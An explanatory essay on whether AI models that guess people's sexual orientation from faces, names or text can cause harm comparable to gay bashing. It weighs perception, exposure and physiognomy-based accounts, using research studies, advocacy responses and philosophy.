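# Gay bashing as a precedent for AI that infers sexual orientation

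## What gay bashing is and what it means for a model to infer sexual orientation

Gay bashing is an attack on someone the attacker believes to be gay, lesbian, bisexual or transgender. The attack may be a beating or a killing, and people also use the phrase more loosely for bullying, harassment and hostile speech. Merriam-Webster's entry *Gay-bashing* dates the word to 1977 and defines it broadly as cruel or unfair treatment of people who are gay "or are perceived to be gay", and narrowly as an act of homophobic violence.

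Over the past decade, researchers have trained AI models to guess who is gay from photographs, writing and other personal data, and people who worry about such models have cited gay bashing as a precedent. They reason that attackers have always acted on guesses, so a straight man whom strangers take for gay can get the same beating as a gay man. If the same is true of AI, a model's wrong guesses are dangerous as well as its right ones. But an attacker judges someone in front of him, while a model produces a probability and can do so for millions of people who never learn of it.

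### Hate crime and the identity of the victim

A hate crime, or bias crime, is an ordinary offence such as assault, threats or vandalism that the offender commits out of hostility to a group. Hate crimes and gay bashing overlap but are not the same. Taunting a classmate as gay is gay bashing in the dictionary's broad sense but often not a crime, while painting a slur on a gay bar may be a hate crime even if nobody is hurt. *Physiognomy Revisited* (Datta, Dutta and KhudaBukhsh, 2026), a study of how AI image models handle race and sexual orientation, cites an FBI figure that about one in five hate crimes in the United States targets LGBTQ+ people. The figure covers only recorded crime, since police can count only what victims report to them.

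Definitions differ on whether the victim must be gay or only be thought gay by the attacker. The Homosaurus, a vocabulary that libraries and archives use to catalogue LGBTQ+ material, lists "gay bashing" as a synonym in its entry *Anti-gay violence* (2019). The entry confines the term to physical force meant to harm or kill gay men "on the basis of their identity". Read literally, this definition excludes lesbians and straight men whose attackers mistook them for gay. Merriam-Webster's broad sense of the term includes those men.

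The broader definition fits the conduct better, because an attacker has only impressions to go on, such as clothes, a way of walking, or two men leaving a bar together. He acts on the victim's perceived identity, whether or not it is true. So does an official or a computer system that sorts people. Datta and colleagues count 66 countries that criminalise same-sex activity and six United Nations members that punish it with death, and police in such places also have to decide whom to suspect. Still, the Homosaurus wording correctly reflects that the hostility is towards gay people, even when the victim is straight.

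### What counts as being gay

Judging whether an attacker or a model is wrong about someone's sexual orientation requires a definition of sexual orientation. The term covers whom a person is attracted to, whom they have sex with and what they call themselves, and these do not always match. A teenager may know he is attracted to boys without ever having kissed one. A woman may call herself a lesbian after twenty years of marriage to a man. Some men regularly have sex with men and sincerely describe themselves as straight. A survey that asks about behaviour will therefore count a different set of people from one that asks what people call themselves.

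Actual identity means how a person describes their own sexual orientation, even if they have told nobody. This definition gives the person the final say, and it is close to what most studies can measure, since they usually take their labels from self-reports. Its drawback is that a man who sleeps with men but calls himself straight counts as straight. A model that flags him as gay is therefore wrong by this standard, though an attacker who found out about his private life would be unlikely to care what he calls himself.

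Inference means using other data about a person to guess a trait they have not disclosed. A program infers that someone is gay if it guesses this from their holiday photographs, but not if it copies the word "gay" from their public profile.

### How a classifier makes its guess

The usual tool for this is a classifier, a program that learns to sort items into categories from labeled examples. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) trained simple classifiers on Reddit comments whose writers were tagged with traits such as gender, country of origin and personality type. An embedding model first turned each comment into a long list of numbers, with similar texts getting similar lists, and the classifiers learned to predict the tags from these lists. They could often do better than a naive guess, by a margin that varied with the trait and the topic.

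One of their methods, logistic regression, shows what is going on inside. The program multiplies each number in the list (x₁, x₂ and so on) by a weight (w₁, w₂ and so on), adds the results to a constant b, and squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ))

Training adjusts the weights until examples labelled "gay", say, tend to score high and examples labelled "straight" tend to score low. The developers then test the program on examples they held back, to see whether what it learned generalizes or only fits the training examples.

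Nobody tells the program which features should matter, so it uses whatever separates the two groups. Datta and colleagues saw this with a different trait. They had an AI system edit faces to look as if the person did or did not have a criminal record, and a classifier told the two sets apart with about 97% accuracy. The editing system had added police placards and mugshot backgrounds to the "criminals", and trivial details like these can produce high accuracy in a test.

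To turn scores into decisions, somebody has to choose a threshold, the score above which the model flags a person as probably gay. Suppose a model gives three gay people scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three straight people scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2.

| Threshold | People with a flag | Straight people with a flag | Gay people without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
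| 0.35 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A straight person whom the model flags as gay is a false positive, and a gay person whom it misses is a false negative. Lowering the threshold for a flag reduces false negatives but increases false positives, and no setting in this example removes both. Whoever runs the model chooses the threshold according to which mistake they mind less. A police force hunting for gay men might accept questioning several straight men for each gay man it finds. Bisexual people fit badly into this scheme because many studies give the model only two labels. A bisexual woman flagged as gay is neither a false positive nor quite a correct answer.

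Because the errors change with the threshold, researchers often report a measure that does not depend on it, the AUC ("area under the curve"). This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen gay person a higher score than a randomly chosen straight one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. The six people above form nine gay–straight pairs, and the gay person has the higher score in seven of them, so the AUC is 7/9, or about 0.78. *A Replication Study* (2019) recounts that in the best-known study of faces, which Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski published in 2018, human judges looking at photographs reached an AUC of 0.61 for men and 0.54, barely above guessing, for women.

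The AUC doesn't reflect the base rate, the share of gay people in the population being searched. It always compares one gay person with one straight person, so it is the same whether half the people in a crowd are gay or one in fifty. The base rate matters to anyone who acts on the flags because it helps determine the precision, the share of flagged people who are gay. A low base rate can also make a useless program look accurate. If 5% of people are gay, a program that labels everyone straight is right 95% of the time but finds no gay people.

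The mix of training examples also affects what a score means. If half the people in the training data were gay, the chance that a randomly chosen member of the public with a score of 0.8 is gay is much lower than 80%, because gay people make up a far smaller share of the public than of the training data.

### Asking a chatbot

Until recently, anyone who wanted a model to guess a person's sexual orientation had to collect labelled examples and train a classifier. Now a user can type the question into a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Gemini. These systems are trained on vast quantities of text and images, from which they learn associations between people's names, looks, turns of phrase and traits. Many are vision-language models, which can also answer questions about pictures.

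Datta and colleagues showed a Gemini model and an OpenAI model a sample of 150 AI-generated faces and asked whether each person was gay or straight. Both models consistently refused, usually replying that appearance can't show a person's sexual orientation. When the researchers showed two faces and asked which person was more likely to be gay, the models refused a little over 90% of the time.

The same researchers then gave the models 1,002 AI-generated faces and told them to make each person look gay or look straight, without adding flags, symbols or other people. Gemini almost never refused. OpenAI's model refused between 17% and 30% of requests, depending on the set of faces, and refused "gay" requests more often than "straight" ones. A separate classifier could tell the "gay" edits from the "straight" ones with 83% to 88% accuracy, where chance is 50%. Its accuracy fell to about chance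 when it compared two batches of "gay" edits with each other, or two batches of "straight" ones.

The people in those pictures do not exist and have no actual identity, so the experiment cannot show that the models would guess correctly about real people. It does show that the models have a consistent stereotype of what a gay person looks like, which is perceived identity without any actual identity. The refusals do not remove that stereotype, and not every developer adds them. Qwen, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run on their own machines), refused none of the edits. The main runs date from the winter of 2025–26, and an informal repeat of some of them in August 2026 gave the same pattern.

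A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, may be able to guess a person's sexual orientation from their name alone. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) tested what eight of these models connect with a person's name. To separate memory from inference, they used the names of 100 famous people, whom the models had surely read about, and 100 invented names, which the models could not have read about. They also let ordinary Europeans test their own names with OpenAI's GPT-4o. It got these volunteers' sexual orientation right 82.9% of the time, according to the marketing trade site PPC Land in *Your name tells GPT-4o more about you than you think* (2026).

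That figure is much weaker evidence than it looks. Most people are straight, so a program that answered "heterosexual" for every name would probably do about as well. PPC Land reports that accuracy held up fairly well for people with less common traits, which counts against blind guessing, but its example is blue eyes, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory. Each of the 303 volunteers tested three traits out of fifty, so the figure is based only on the smaller group who picked orientation. The tool also gave the model a hint. Volunteers typed in the true answer beforehand, and the tool sent its first two letters, among twenty random pairs, for the model to complete. When a phrase about someone's orientation ends in "he", the model has little left to guess. Staufer and Morehouse adjusted for the model's answers about an unnamed person, which should correct for some of this, though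 it is hard to tell how much.

In their tests on famous and invented names, the researchers also found that the models often gave stock answers with high confidence, meaning that the answers kept converging on one value however the researchers phrased the prompt. The stock answer was "ambidextrous" for handedness and "bisexual" for sexual orientation. They write that "confidence is not correctness". A chatbot user doesn't see scores or have to pick a threshold, as someone training a classifier does, and can't tell from a one-word answer how many other people would have got the same one.

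If attackers act on what they believe a person is, does the harm of a model's guess depend at all on whether the guess is right? Does it matter that a model can guess about everyone, while an attacker guesses only about the people he happens to meet?

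## The case that being taken for gay is enough to be harmed

People who think a wrong guess can be as dangerous as a right one reason roughly as follows:

1. Someone who attacks or punishes gay people acts on what he believes about a person's sexual orientation.
2. The belief doesn't have to be true. A straight man gets hurt if the attacker thinks he is gay.
3. A model's flag can supply the belief.
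4. So a model that is wrong about a person can get that person hurt, just as a model that is right can.

The conclusion is about the harm to each person flagged, but a model's accuracy still affects who is flagged. Suppose two models each flag 100 people as gay, and one is right about 90 of them while the other is right about 10. If police arrest everyone flagged, both models lead to 100 arrests, but the more accurate one leads to the arrest of 90 gay people and the other only 10. Gay people therefore have good reason to fear the more accurate model more.

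### Who has argued this

Published critics come close to making this argument. In September 2017, news spread of Wang and Kosinski's Stanford University study of faces, which used photographs from a dating site. *GLAAD and HRC Denounce Study* (Towle, 2017) reprinted the response of two American advocacy groups, GLAAD and the Human Rights Campaign (HRC). Ashland Johnson of HRC asked readers to imagine a brutal regime using the research against "people they believed to be gay". Johnson also said that the study threatened the safety and privacy of "LGBTQ and non-LGBTQ people alike", which makes most sense if the regime would also hurt the people it got wrong. Jim Halloran of GLAAD was more explicit, and warned of harm to straight people whom the technology wrongly identified as gay.

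Wang and Kosinski replied that if their findings were wrong, they had merely raised a false alarm, but if they were right, GLAAD and HRC were endangering their own constituents by dismissing the findings. They were assuming that a model that can't detect gay people can't do much harm, which Johnson and Halloran had disputed.

Some journalists sided with the advocates on this point. Vincent (2017), in *The invention of AI ‘gaydar’*, discussed the study's weaknesses at length but wrote that accuracy "isn't really the point", because people who believe that AI can detect sexual orientation will use it. He imagined someone in Chechnya, where there were reports of camps for gay men, scanning profile pictures from Russian social media. Quartz's *Do our faces show the world clues to our sexuality?* raises a similar concern that accuracy stops mattering once an autocrat embraces the idea.

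Writing about sub-Saharan Africa, the legal scholar Okechukwu Effoduh (2025) argued in *“AI gaydar” and the consequences for Queer privacy in Africa* that the potential harm extends to "anyone and everyone who is likely to be falsely identified". He added that even the perception that such technology is in use can make queer people in the region less safe.

None of these writers mentions gay bashing. They are mostly concerned with governments and police, though Effoduh includes "non-state actors". The four-step argument is therefore a reconstruction that combines their warnings about regimes with the familiar fact that street attackers act on impressions. Regimes and street attackers may treat a doubtful guess differently, because a regime has files, courts and time to investigate, which a street attacker usually lacks.

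### Three philosophers on being taken for something

Philosophers asked how other people's beliefs can determine someone's position in society well before anyone trained a model to guess sexual orientation. Jean-Paul Sartre took up the question in 1944, as Jews who had survived the German occupation were returning home. In *Anti-Semite and Jew*, Sartre (1946) rejected race, religion and nationality as explanations of what Jews have in common. He concluded that they share the experience of living among people who take them for Jews: "The Jew is one whom other men consider a Jew."

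Read literally, that sentence also covers a Catholic whose neighbours wrongly think he is Jewish. But the people Sartre describes around it are Jewish. He mentions a girl who did not know the word "Jew" until she was fifteen, and a doctor at Fontainebleau who brought up his children without telling them they were Jewish. Such children discover that strangers know something about them that they don't know themselves, which is closer to exposure than to mistaken identity.

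Sartre thought that the yellow star, which the Germans forced Jews to wear, only took to an extreme what had gone on before the war, when a Jew's name, face and gestures already marked him out in any café. People now also give names and faces to AI models. Both people and models can wrongly infer from a name or face that someone is Jewish or gay.

In a preface to the 1995 edition of Sartre's *Anti-Semite and Jew*, the political theorist Michael Walzer criticises Sartre for treating Jewishness as empty apart from anti-Semitism, as if there were no Jewish religion, learning or community. The American Scholar's *A State of Perpetual Unease* describes the book as "untethered to history" but terrifyingly right about people who hate Jews. An objection like Walzer's would apply to anyone who said that being gay just means being thought gay, since two men who have lived together for thirty years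 are a couple whatever the neighbours suppose. But the argument about harm requires only that hostile people respond to what they think someone is, and Walzer's criticism doesn't refute that.

In *Gender and Race*, the American philosopher Sally Haslanger (2000) defines a woman as someone whom society systematically subordinates and who is "marked" for this treatment by "observed or imagined bodily features". People presume that these features are evidence of a female's role in reproduction. She defines a racialized group in the same way, except that people presume the features are evidence of ancestry in a certain part of the world.

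Her wording allows for two kinds of mistake. People may imagine a feature that isn't there, or they may see a real feature and draw a false conclusion from it. A model can likewise misread a blurred photograph, or correctly detect a style of moustache and wrongly treat it as a sign that the wearer is gay.

Haslanger's definitions are about gender and race. Extending them to sexual orientation means counting more than bodily features, since people also guess who is gay from clothes, friends and manner. Her fuller definition also requires that others observe or imagine the features "regularly and for the most part", so a straight man whom strangers once mistook for gay does not meet it. She has another definition for someone who "functions as" a woman in a particular setting, and a version of it for sexual orientation would fit him better. If police kept a flag on file marking him as gay and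 consulted it at every checkpoint, he would come closer to meeting the fuller definition, because officials would repeatedly take him for gay.

Haslanger acknowledges that she is proposing useful meanings for words rather than reporting how people already use them. Her work therefore can't prove that being taken for gay is the same as being gay, but it provides a precise way to describe a social position that a person can occupy because others are mistaken about them.

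The Icelandic philosopher Ásta has turned this idea into a general theory. In her 2018 book *Categories We Live By*, she treats social properties as statuses that other people confer. According to a review titled *Ásta, Categories We Live By*, people confer a status on someone they perceive to have another trait, the "base property", which they are trying to track. The person need not actually have that trait.

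She separates statuses that officials confer under rules, such as permission to drive, from those that people confer informally through how they behave. A police officer who records a man as homosexual confers the first kind, and a gang that decides a passer-by is gay confers the second. A model's output could influence either, but on this account the model itself confers no status. Flagging a man as gay changes his status only when people with some power over him treat the flag as informative.

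Ásta's theory implies that a gay man does not have the social status of a gay man among people who don't suspect he is gay. Critics have objected that this excludes closeted people from a category they belong to. The theory does seem incomplete as an account of who is gay, but it is much better at predicting whom an attacker will pick, because a closeted man is safe from gay bashing until somebody suspects him. If a model flags both him and a straight colleague as gay, and a potential attacker sees the flags, they are in the same danger.

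### Belief and suspicion

A flag marks someone as only probably gay, but people often act on suspicion, and how much suspicion they need depends on how much they mind being wrong. Vincent pointed out that a malicious user of the Stanford model could not be sure that any particular answer was correct. Only if persecutors needed certainty would this be a serious objection to the claim that a flag can supply the belief.

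Suppose an official thinks there is a probability *p* that a flagged man is gay. Call the value he places on punishing a gay man G, and the cost to him of punishing a straight man by mistake M. If he weighs the two, he will act when

p × G > (1 − p) × M, which is the same as p > M / (G + M).

An official who minds a mistake as much as he values a success needs *p* to be above one half before he acts. If he minds a mistake only a ninth as much, anything above 0.1 is enough. If he doesn't mind mistakes at all, he will act on any suspicion, however weak.

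In this calculation *p* is the official's own estimate of the model's precision, which may be far from the true figure. A poor model can therefore get people hurt either because the official overrates it or because he knows it is poor and does not care. But an official who knows that most of the flags are wrong, and who would be embarrassed to arrest straight men, has a reason not to act on the list. Accuracy matters in his case, so Vincent's remark is too strong as a general rule. Vincent ends by urging people to understand the technology's limits before it does damage, which would be pointless if those limits did not affect anyone's behaviour.

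The same reasoning helps explain how critics can call these models both useless and dangerous without contradicting themselves. An unreliable model can still be dangerous if someone trusts it too much. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (2021), a study of how AI affects queer communities, finds flaws in the methods and concepts behind systems that predict sexual orientation. It also warns that systems that rely on people's recorded interests and interactions could seriously endanger queer people's privacy.

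It also means that public statements about a model can change how dangerous it is. GLAAD and HRC urged the media to report the flaws in the Stanford study. If a tool is poor, reporting its flaws protects people as long as its would-be users hear about them, while a headline that AI can tell who is gay has the opposite effect. But if a tool works fairly well, calling it junk may leave gay people unprepared. Quartz notes that the news site LGBTQ Nation disagreed with GLAAD for a similar reason, arguing that the research had identified a potential threat. A model can be too weak to justify the headlines and still be accurate enough to worry about.

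There is little direct evidence that a model's false output has led to an attack on someone, but an incident in Nigeria offers partial evidence. According to The Polis Project's *How AI Like Grok and Social Media Platforms Silence Queer Nigerian Voices*, a video of a group of men humiliating a woman spread on the social network X in September 2025. When users asked Grok, the chatbot built into X, what was happening, it wrongly identified the scene in two replies as an anti-LGBTQ+ flogging in southern Nigeria.

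The article adds that Nigerians increasingly use Grok to check whether stories are true, so the false answer went to people who were inclined to trust it. This partly supports the idea that a model can lead people to believe something false. But Grok was wrong about an event, and it was not classifying named people as gay or straight. The article doesn't report any harm from the replies.

A model also has to be usable before it can lead anyone to believe that someone is gay. In 2023 a Swiss team reported that a model could distinguish gay from straight men with 83% accuracy from the electrical activity of their brains. One of the researchers, Sebastian Olbrich, told Coda Story that this would not be a practicable method for persecution, and that there was no proof it could work on unwilling subjects. Recording brain activity takes equipment and, most likely, cooperation, whereas anybody can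 copy a photograph from a public profile. A less accurate model that works from photographs could well do more damage than a more accurate one that needs a laboratory.

The critics whom Coda Story interviewed were not reassured. Qinlan Shen, a machine learning researcher, thought that this whole class of technology would become a tool of repression in countries that punish LGBT+ expression. Olbrich was talking about only one such tool, and his defence does little to justify models that work from photographs.

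### Whether anyone would check

Street attackers have little chance to check whether someone is gay, and perhaps little wish to. An official with a list of names has more time and may have reasons to check. Wrongful arrests take up police time, a court may ask for evidence, and someone on the list could have powerful relatives. If officials checked carefully, a model's mistakes would lead to fewer wrongful punishments than the argument implies.

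Officials who wanted to check a model's guess that a man is gay would probably have little to check it against. A wife and children prove little, since gay men marry women too. Asking him doesn't help either, because in a country that imprisons gay people, gay and straight men will both deny it. Hostile officials also don't always want precision. The Conversation's *Using AI to determine queer sexuality is misconceived and dangerous*, written by legal scholars, mentions a Malaysian government guide to identifying homosexuals by physical and social characteristics. It raises the concern that such information encourages institutions and individuals to spot supposed deviants and punish or harass them. A government that publishes such a guide is unlikely to care much about a model's error rate. When critics objected that Kosinski's study ignored bisexual people, he told Quartz that someone using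 the method maliciously wouldn't split hairs over whether a person was bisexual or gay.

States do check whether someone is gay when a positive finding would oblige them to act. The Conversation also describes how the Czech Republic tested men who sought asylum on the ground that they were gay. Officials attached electrodes to the men's penises and measured arousal while the men watched gay pornography. The article calls the tests a violation of privacy and wholly inaccurate, and notes that the European Court of Justice has condemned humiliating tests.

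In an asylum case, being taken for straight can be dangerous. If officials used a face-reading model to assess claims, they could send a gay refugee back to the country he had fled because the model scored him as straight. This fits the general principle that people suffer for what others believe about them, but not the narrower claim that being taken for gay is what endangers them.

The Czech case also suggests that checking can itself do harm. A man whom police eventually clear has still been detained and questioned. If officers talk to his employer or his parents, those people learn what the police suspected, and some may go on suspecting it after the police have stopped.

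Checking the guess rarely prevents violence against people wrongly taken for gay, because the error usually comes to light too late. If a gang breaks a man's jaw and learns the next day that he is straight, he has still been injured. This argument is strongest when little time passes between the guess and the attack. When a model produces a list of names, days or months may pass before anyone acts on it, and a correction made in that time would spare the person entirely.

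GLAAD's June 2026 recommendations to AI companies included keeping humans in charge of oversight, according to Axios' *GLAAD warns AI could deepen anti-LGBTQ bias* (2026). Human oversight is a sensible safeguard when the overseer wants to get things right, for example in hiring or lending. It protects people much less when the overseer is a policeman looking for gay men to arrest. A man also can't ask for a correction if he never learns that he has been listed as gay.

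## The rival accounts: exposure of a true secret, and the sorting itself

According to the perception account, being taken for gay is enough for a person to be harmed. A closeted gay man and his straight colleague are therefore in equal danger once an attacker sees that a model has flagged them both as gay. The closeted man could fairly answer that he has more to lose, because he has spent years making sure nobody at work suspects him and the model is right about him.

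That answer leads to the exposure account, in which the worst thing a model can do is reveal a secret. In a third view, the sorting account, the wrong occurs earlier, when someone decides to infer sexual orientation from a face at all.

### Why a correct guess might be the worse one

Police who want to arrest gay men don't need a model to find the ones who live openly. Straight men run some risk of being flagged by mistake. A model makes the most difference to gay men who have hidden successfully, because the police previously had no reason to look at them. A model that guesses at random will flag few of these men and a better model will flag more, so on the exposure account the danger rises with accuracy.

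In *Author Note*, a reply to their critics last updated in March 2022, Kosinski and Wang defend their study of faces on these grounds. They write that choosing when and to whom to reveal one's sexual orientation matters for safety as well as well-being, because governments, neighbours and families still abuse gay people. They deny having built a tool for finding anyone. Facial recognition software turns each face into a list of numbers to match photographs of the same person, and Kosinski and Wang found that these numbers differ predictably between gay and straight faces. If so, an organisation that stores such numbers for an ordinary purpose such as unlocking doors also holds clues to who is gay.

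They justify publishing by arguing that governments and technology companies already understood this while gay people did not. They had used off-the-shelf software and public data, so they thought the paper would give no advantage to anyone who wanted to invade privacy. They also cite as a precedent Kosinski's warning in a 2013 paper that algorithms could work out intimate traits from people's Facebook "Likes". Anyone could then see Likes by default, and according to the note Facebook hid them within a few weeks.

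The precedent counts in their favour, but a face is harder to hide than a "Like". The paper also probably gave someone an advantage, since a security service deciding whether to pay for such a system would benefit from knowing that one had already worked. Kosinski and Wang themselves expect hackers and foreign intelligence services to ignore privacy laws, and they doubt that many people will cover their faces. They conclude that gay people's safety will depend less on privacy than on tolerance and the protection of human rights. That may be right over decades, but the warning is of little use to a gay man in a country that executes gay men.

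They also write that they would be "delighted if our results were wrong", which makes sense only if the danger comes from accuracy.

### What a true flag does that a false one does not

If police question a straight man because of a false flag, he can truthfully deny being gay, but a gay man has to lie, confess or refuse to answer, and any former lover can contradict the lie. His phone may also contain revealing messages, or a friend may talk under pressure. A score far too weak to convict anyone may still be enough for the police to decide whose phone to search, and the search will turn up proof only if the flag was right.

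A true secret also gives a blackmailer more leverage. When the threat is to tell a man's wife that he is gay, a straight man can tell her about the threat himself, but a closeted man can't explain it honestly without revealing his secret.

Exposure can spread to other people. *The Moral Significance of Privacy Dependencies*, by Munch and Mainz, examines how people who share information about themselves can help others learn personal things about someone else. Once the police know that a man is gay, the friend beside him in ten years of holiday photographs becomes a suspect, even if the friend has never put a picture online. If the police wrongly believe that a straight man is gay, they may suspect the same friend, but there is no romantic relationship to find.

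Someone can lose their family over a false rumour or a true one. But parents who throw out their son because of a false rumour can take him back without changing their minds about gay people. If the rumour is true, they have to change their minds or he has to pretend to be straight. Exposure still does some harm when the parents are kind. A student who meant to tell her mother after her exams loses that choice if somebody else's software reveals it first.

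A lesbian flagged by an AI may have told her friends years ago, so whether the flag exposes her depends on who sees it. In *The Particularized Judgment Account of Privacy*, the philosopher Alan Rubel (2011) defines privacy as a relation between a person, some matter such as health or money, and particular other people. On this account, she can have no privacy about her sexual orientation with respect to her flatmates and complete privacy with respect to her employer. So "she was already out" is often a poor excuse for passing the flag on to someone else.

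### How different a false accusation is

A straight man's denial that he is gay may do him little good, since gay men will deny it too. Once a village has made up its mind, each further denial can look like a sign that he has something to hide. Wachter and Mittelstadt, in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019), argue more generally that organisations draw conclusions from large collections of data that the people concerned cannot predict, understand or refute. The accused can usually explain whatever prompted a neighbour's accusation, such as a late visitor, but he cannot do this for a score that a program has computed from thousands of numbers.

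Rubel goes further and argues that a falsehood can take away someone's privacy. Some older theories rule this out because they treat privacy as a matter of others knowing facts. In his example, a clinic attaches one patient's name to another's medical history and then releases it. The false history is more flattering than her own, so she can't complain of damage, yet she still seems to have a complaint about her privacy. He also imagines doctors discovering, decades after someone's diagnosis became public, that the disease does not exist. It would be odd to conclude that the patient had never lost any privacy.

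By Rubel's own definition, a person has privacy when others are limited in the reasonable judgments they can make that distinguish that person from everyone else. If a model that flags people as gay is usually right, someone who sees it flag a straight man has good reason to believe the flag, so he loses privacy although nothing true about him has come out. A more accurate model flags fewer straight people, but those it does flag have a flag that is harder to explain away.

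A false accusation is therefore worse than the exposure account tends to allow. How much more harm a gay man suffers from being flagged than a straight man wrongly flagged as gay depends on the persecutor. The difference is greatest when the persecutor wants proof, as a blackmailer or prosecutor usually does, because only the gay man's life contains any. A street gang that doesn't want proof treats both men alike.

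Some philosophers would say that guessing a man's sexual orientation from a public photograph does not invade his privacy, whether or not the guess is correct. *Inferences and the Right to Privacy* defends a principle of this kind, on which a man who has given up his claim to keep a photograph private has no separate claim against what people infer from it. This is plausible when a colleague notices a wedding ring, but less so when the man could not have known what a program would find in the picture, which is the difficulty Wachter and Mittelstadt describe. The exposure account is about harm, however, and a son whose parents throw him out is homeless whether or not anyone violated his rights.

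Wachter and Mittelstadt propose a "right to reasonable inferences". Before drawing an inference that threatens someone's privacy or reputation, or an unverifiable one that will feed into an important decision, an organisation would have to justify three things:

1. why the data are an acceptable basis for the inference;
2. why the inference is relevant and acceptable for the purpose;
3. whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable.

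The person could also challenge an unreasonable inference. Only the third condition concerns accuracy, so an employer with an excellent model for spotting gay applicants could meet it and still fail the first two. The procedure suits the exposure account because it restrains correct guesses as well as wrong ones. But Wachter and Mittelstadt also write that an inference's possible effect on someone's life does not depend on its accuracy, which is close to the perception account. A police force hunting for gay men would ignore the procedure.

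### The objection to sorting people by their faces

Both accounts so far apply only when there is somebody hostile, or at least somebody the person would rather not tell. In a country where nobody minds who is gay, an advertising firm might score each passing face for sexual orientation to choose between two holiday adverts. Nobody there would be in danger and hardly anyone would be keeping their orientation secret, but on the sorting account the firm would still be doing something wrong.

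Critics often call such systems physiognomy, the practice of judging a person's character from the face or body. Stark and Hutson (2022), in *Physiognomic Artificial Intelligence*, trace its organised form to the eighteenth-century Swiss theologian Johann Kaspar Lavater, who collected and categorised facial features. Physiognomy became popular in Victorian Britain, where people newly arrived in large cities wanted a quick way to judge strangers and anybody could become an expert in it. Datta and colleagues note that Nazi officials later measured skulls and noses to sort people by race.

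Stark and Hutson call software physiognomic if it infers or ranks people's character, abilities, prospects or membership of a legally protected group from their physical or behavioural characteristics. They consider such software "unjust and discriminatory in principle" and ask lawmakers to abolish it. *Physiognomy in the Age of AI* places Wang and Kosinski's study in the physiognomic tradition, which held that people's appearance reveals both their nature and their value to society.

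Kosinski and Wang reply that the old physiognomists did rely on superstition and racist theories, but that a badly supported claim can still be true. They say modern studies show that people guess traits from faces slightly better than chance, and conclude that faces must contain some information about character. This is a fair answer to anyone who says that such a model cannot work, but it does not answer the charge of injustice, because even an accurate measurement can be one that nobody should take.

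Stark and Hutson blur this distinction when they describe such systems as no better than random number generators. If the systems are wrong in principle, their accuracy doesn't matter, and a critic who objects that they are useless loses that objection as soon as one of them beats chance. Stark and Hutson also acknowledge that their very broad definition groups harmful systems with others that seem benign. One app concluded from the square jawline of a writer for McGill University that the writer "commits long term", and it is hard to see the same injustice in that as in a list of suspected homosexuals.

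### Reading a signal as if it were a symptom

Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) make a more careful criticism in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*. They accept that the classifiers found something but dispute what it was. "Gaydar", a blend of "gay" and "radar", originally meant gay people's knack for recognising one another through subtle signals. It arose among people who wanted to find each other without the majority noticing. In the studies that made the news, it became a test that anyone, or any machine, could apply to a cropped face.

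They call the mistake the fallacy of decontextualized measurement. Researchers make it when they treat a social matter as if it were a throat swab, which either contains the bacterium or doesn't. They demand a yes or no, although people give off clearer signals in some settings than in others. They test on samples in which half the people are gay, and they remove the setting, as when psychologists cut the hair and ears off photographs and asked students who was gay.

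For the second of these steps Gelman and colleagues work out the consequence. If *p* is the base rate, α the share of gay people whom the test flags, and β the share of straight people whom it correctly leaves alone, then

precision = pα / (pα + (1 − p)(1 − β)).

With 4% of people gay and both α and β at 0.9, the precision is 0.036/0.132, or about 27%, so nearly three flags in four are wrong. Even a test that caught every gay person would have to classify roughly 96% of straight people correctly before half of its flags were correct.

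The loss of the setting matters more for the sorting account because it changes what the model has detected. Wang and Kosinski noticed that gay men's faces were brighter in their dating-site photographs, and suggested that straight men might have more testosterone. Gelman and colleagues suggest instead that gay men may be more likely to touch up their profile pictures. If so, the model has detected a choice a man made with possible boyfriends in mind, and the researchers have described it as a trait of his body. The same applies to the baseball caps in lesbians' profile pictures.

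Treating the signal as a symptom also turns gender nonconformity into evidence of being gay. Gelman and colleagues write that people can readily see that a man's face is somewhat feminine, but that how this relates to being gay is unclear. The confusion harms both soft-featured straight men and rugged gay men. The exposure account does not cover the straight man, who has no secret, and the perception account applies only when somebody means to act on the mistake.

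Gelman and colleagues stop short of a moral verdict. They think studies of faces may be worth doing if researchers bring the social context back in, perhaps by working with people who know it. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Is your face gay?* (2022) is harsher and argues that researchers who ask such questions risk recreating flawed human thinking. A moral objection needs an argument about harm, and one such argument is that the technology encourages people to believe they can read faces themselves. According to *Facing Identity* (2024), facial recognition has renewed and amplified the idea that sexuality and criminality show in the face. Someone who believes this can single out a stranger as gay without any software.

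Goldenfein (2019), in *The Profiling Potential of Computer Vision and the Challenge of Computational Empiricism*, points to another part of Wang and Kosinski's conclusion, that faces contain more information about sexual orientation than the human brain can perceive. People who accept this can no longer check a program's result by looking at the person. If a man's friends all say he doesn't seem gay, a believer can answer that the program detects more than they can.

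Datta and colleagues had image models edit invented faces to look gay or straight, which comes close to sorting with no victim. The researchers then gave the edited pictures back to the models and asked for a short character sketch of each person, without mentioning how they had made the pictures. Across more than 28,000 sketches, the models unusually often described the men edited to look gay as jewellery designers and fashion stylists, and the women edited to look straight as nurses. The stereotype had passed from the picture into the text. Because no real person suffered, the result is useful to the sorting account but is weak evidence of harm.

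People sort one another all the time, and gay people do it with gaydar, which raises an obvious objection. But when two gay men recognise each other in a café, both want this to happen, and either can stop signalling. Someone who scans the café with a camera has neither man's consent and could scan everyone else in the room as well.

### Changing how one looks in order to pass

Many gay people already dress, speak and gesture to pass as straight. Those who believe that software can infer sexual orientation from a face have another reason to do so. A lesbian teacher might read that the lesbians in Kosinski and Wang's sample tended to wear less eye make-up, higher necklines and more baseball caps, and then dress differently for her staff photograph.

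Kosinski and Wang doubt that such efforts would fully work. They write that people make many grooming and fashion choices without noticing, and that removing the remaining clues might mean changing one's way of life. They also describe the differences between gay and straight faces as small, spread across many features, and too subtle for people to see, so the teacher can't check in a mirror whether she passes as straight.

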